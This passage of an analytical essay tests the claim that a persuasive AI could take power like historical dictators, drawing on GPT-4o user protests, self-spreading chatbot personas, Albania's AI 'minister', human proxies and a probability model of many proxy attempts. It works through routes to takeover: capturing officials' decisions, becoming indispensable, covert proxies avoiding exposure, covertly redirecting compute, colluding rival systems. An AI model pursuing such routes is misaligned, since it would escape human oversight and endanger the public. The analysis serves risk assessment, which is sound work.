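Researchers disagree about what moved them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a reasoned complaint about lost abilities. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem. But two studies of the posts found mixed motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a personal attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts. Many other users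 complained that they had built their work around GPT-4o's habits, or that paying customers should be able to choose their own tools. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. (Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, sort the posts.)

The warning about attachment has some merit, because the first protest led OpenAI to reverse its decision and keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. But similar complaints led Coca-Cola to bring back its old recipe in 1985. The users wanted to keep talking to GPT-4o, and there is no sign that many of them wanted it to govern.

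### Users who spread personas

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many belonged to people who believed they had awakened a persona (a lasting character with its own interests) in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. These users posted manifestos the persona had written, campaigned for AI rights, or shared text meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some eventually let the AI write almost all their comments.

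Lopez found that there were hardly any such cases before January 2025, and that they increased suddenly in April and declined noticeably from August, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Most of the users were not psychotic, and some cases seemed harmless or even helpful. The personas sometimes wrote plans for replacing our civilisation, but Lopez calls these attempts "very silly".

There are no figures for how common this was. Lopez searched by hand for people who had been drawn in, which again selects on the outcome, and so learned little about users who had similar conversations but lost interest. Heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible. Some had also started by pasting in a text that was supposed to wake the AI up, so they may already have been looking for such an experience.

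Lopez compares most of these personas to parasites, because they reinforced their users' false beliefs and used them to spread. One commenter replied that the users might be misguided altruists, since someone who sincerely believes that a chatbot is a suffering mind will want to help it. The commenter compared leaving out such beliefs to describing Christianity as an unusual text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings. Lopez answered that many users also enjoyed a sense of importance that the AI had encouraged. A follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict.

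An AI looking for followers could use either motive, since human movements also depend on altruism and self-importance. The larger difficulty is that each of these users was devoted to a different persona, so they were not yet a movement, although Lopez found that the personas usually supported one another's projects. Most of the users also seem to have done little for their personas except write and post, which is far less than the SA did for Hitler.

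### Soldiers and weapons

The argument's defenders have a better case on armed force if the AI does not need armed followers. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Robots and autonomous weapons could remove that check. An AI might not need to control a whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when they kept the rest of the army from intervening.

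All this depends on AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and on armies putting it in charge of weapons. Forethought expects armies to be careful about this, but worries that competition between countries could rush them. An AI that commanded a robot army would have received it from a defence ministry, so this route is little evidence of whether words can raise an army. AI agents can also act directly through software, so they don't have to rely on words.

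### A minister without a signature

Hitler became a dictator by taking over existing offices, but an AI cannot easily hold office. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot on the government's website, would join the cabinet and make public contracts free of corruption. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree appointing the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister". The Albanian constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. An IT specialist told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot", and DW found no evidence that it made any decisions.

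Diella thus had a minister's title and no independent power. By August 2026, Rama was still saying it would eventually help monitor state purchases, and prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Other AI avatars have stood for election or advised governments. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* calls their failure "probably inevitable".

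An AI with power but no formal title would be more dangerous. If it drafted a ministry's decisions and sorted its job applicants, and officials got used to signing whatever it produced, it could gain some of the influence over appointments that Stalin had as general secretary.

An AI could become as hard to remove as Stalin if a ministry no longer had enough people who knew how to do its work. The AI's position seems much weaker than his because officials can change their software, but Stalin's colleagues could have removed him too, and Lenin advised them to do so shortly before he died. They waited until too many of the people who would decide the matter owed Stalin their jobs.

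### Proxies who stop listening

A human proxy could hold office for the AI, but once he had won he would no longer have to obey it. Hitler's sponsors wrongly expected to control him. Captain Mayr, who gave him his first work as a speaker, later joined the Social Democrats and died in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon show that a person can take over a country, but the people most capable of doing so are probably among the least willing to take instructions afterwards.

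Defenders reply that a modern dictator would need AI to watch his population and his officials. If he had also replaced his soldiers and civil servants with AI, as Forethought fears, he could hardly govern without it. This is a serious reply, but it applies mainly once the AI has become indispensable. Before then, he could stop using it, or buy a competing system and ask that one whether to trust the first.

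A proxy might also not know he was one. He might think of the AI as a very good adviser, so the AI would not need to enforce anything. But he would follow its advice only when that seemed to serve his own aims. The AI could get a factory built by telling him it would strengthen the army, though it would have a harder time getting him to give up control of it.

Another objection is that people notice strange events, talk about them and change their behaviour, so a trick that works on a society once may not work again. A computer with a security flaw, by contrast, may run normally one minute and be under an intruder's control the next. One critic of the proxy argument describes power as something close to an efficient market, where easy gains are rare because everyone else is looking for them too.

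Defenders of the argument answer that Lenin's and Hitler's rivals could also react, and still lost. The record is more mixed than either side suggests. Britain restrained Mosley's followers and American radio stations shut Coughlin out, but Schleicher had a ban on the SA lifted because he wanted Hitler's support. Societies usually notice an agitator, but they fail to stop him when the people who could would rather use him.

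Public resistance might also lead people to switch from one company's AI to another's without using AI any less. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a protest in San Francisco against OpenAI's dealings with the military. Most of the protesters the reporter met used AI regularly. Many had recently left ChatGPT, and several professed an "unshakeable loyalty to Claude", the model made by Anthropic.

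### Two hundred tries

Defenders of the argument can concede that any one proxy would probably fail and reply that the AI could support hundreds. If 200 independent attempts each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Now suppose that nobody can succeed without a crisis, that the crisis has a 10% chance of happening, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding if it does. Any single attempt still has a 1% chance overall. But there is a 90% chance that no crisis happens and all 200 attempts fail. If the crisis happens, at least one attempt is almost certain to succeed, so the overall chance of any success is only about 10%, and adding more proxies would not raise it.

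The truth could lie between these cases, since different countries can have different crises. The table's last row adds the risk of exposure. All the numbers here are invented.

| How the 200 attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 1% chance | 87% |
| Ten in each of 20 countries, where each country has its own 10% chance of a crisis and each attempt then has a 10% chance | 74% |
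| All depend on one shared crisis with a 10% chance, and each then has a 10% chance | 10% |
| One after another, each with a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of an exposure that ends the whole scheme | 17% |

In the last case, each attempt is five times as likely to expose the AI as to succeed, so the AI would be exposed before it succeeded five times out of six. A cautious AI might therefore prefer a few proxies to a few hundred.

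The second row is the most favourable realistic case for the AI, but crises tend to spread. The slump of the 1930s hit most of the industrial world at once. If AI caused mass unemployment, it would probably do so in many countries within a few years, and the probability of a shared crisis would then be close to 100% instead of 10%. That would help the AI's proxies enormously, but it would also raise the risk of exposure by giving people everywhere a reason to look for AI behind their politicians.

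### How an AI differs from a human agitator

| | Human agitator | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | One, who has to travel | As many as the available computers can run |
| Patience | One working life | No natural limit, if it stays in service |
| Audience | Mostly public | Private conversations with very many users |
| Legal standing | Can usually vote, own property and hold office | None |
| Dependence | On donors, members and allies | On operators who can alter it or switch it off |
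| Rivals | Often weaker speakers | Other AI systems that may be just as good |

Hitler could speak in only one hall at a time. Forethought thinks that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of systems that outperform human experts, working day and night. But those copies would start out doing the companies' work on the companies' computers, and an AI would have to turn them to its own purposes without anyone noticing.

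Private conversations also give an AI less secrecy than they seem to, because the operator can intervene in them. Wu recounts that in September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Such switches make it hard for an AI to build a personal following. An AI running on computers outside its maker's control would not have this problem, but it would have to find its own users.

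An AI's lack of legal standing may matter less than it seems, because allies in office can sometimes grant that standing. Hitler was not a German citizen until February 1932, when a Nazi minister in the small state of Brunswick arranged a government post for him that carried citizenship and so allowed him to run for president. An AI would need much larger changes to the law, or a proxy who was already a citizen.

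The most important difference in humans' favour is probably that a persuasive AI would have equal rivals. In the June 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did, but a politician who felt threatened by one AI could use another, whereas Strasser had nobody as persuasive as Hitler to turn to. This protection would fail if the rival systems secretly cooperated, if people trusted only the one they were used to, or if one company got far ahead of the others. To prevent the last of these, Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent organisations, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.
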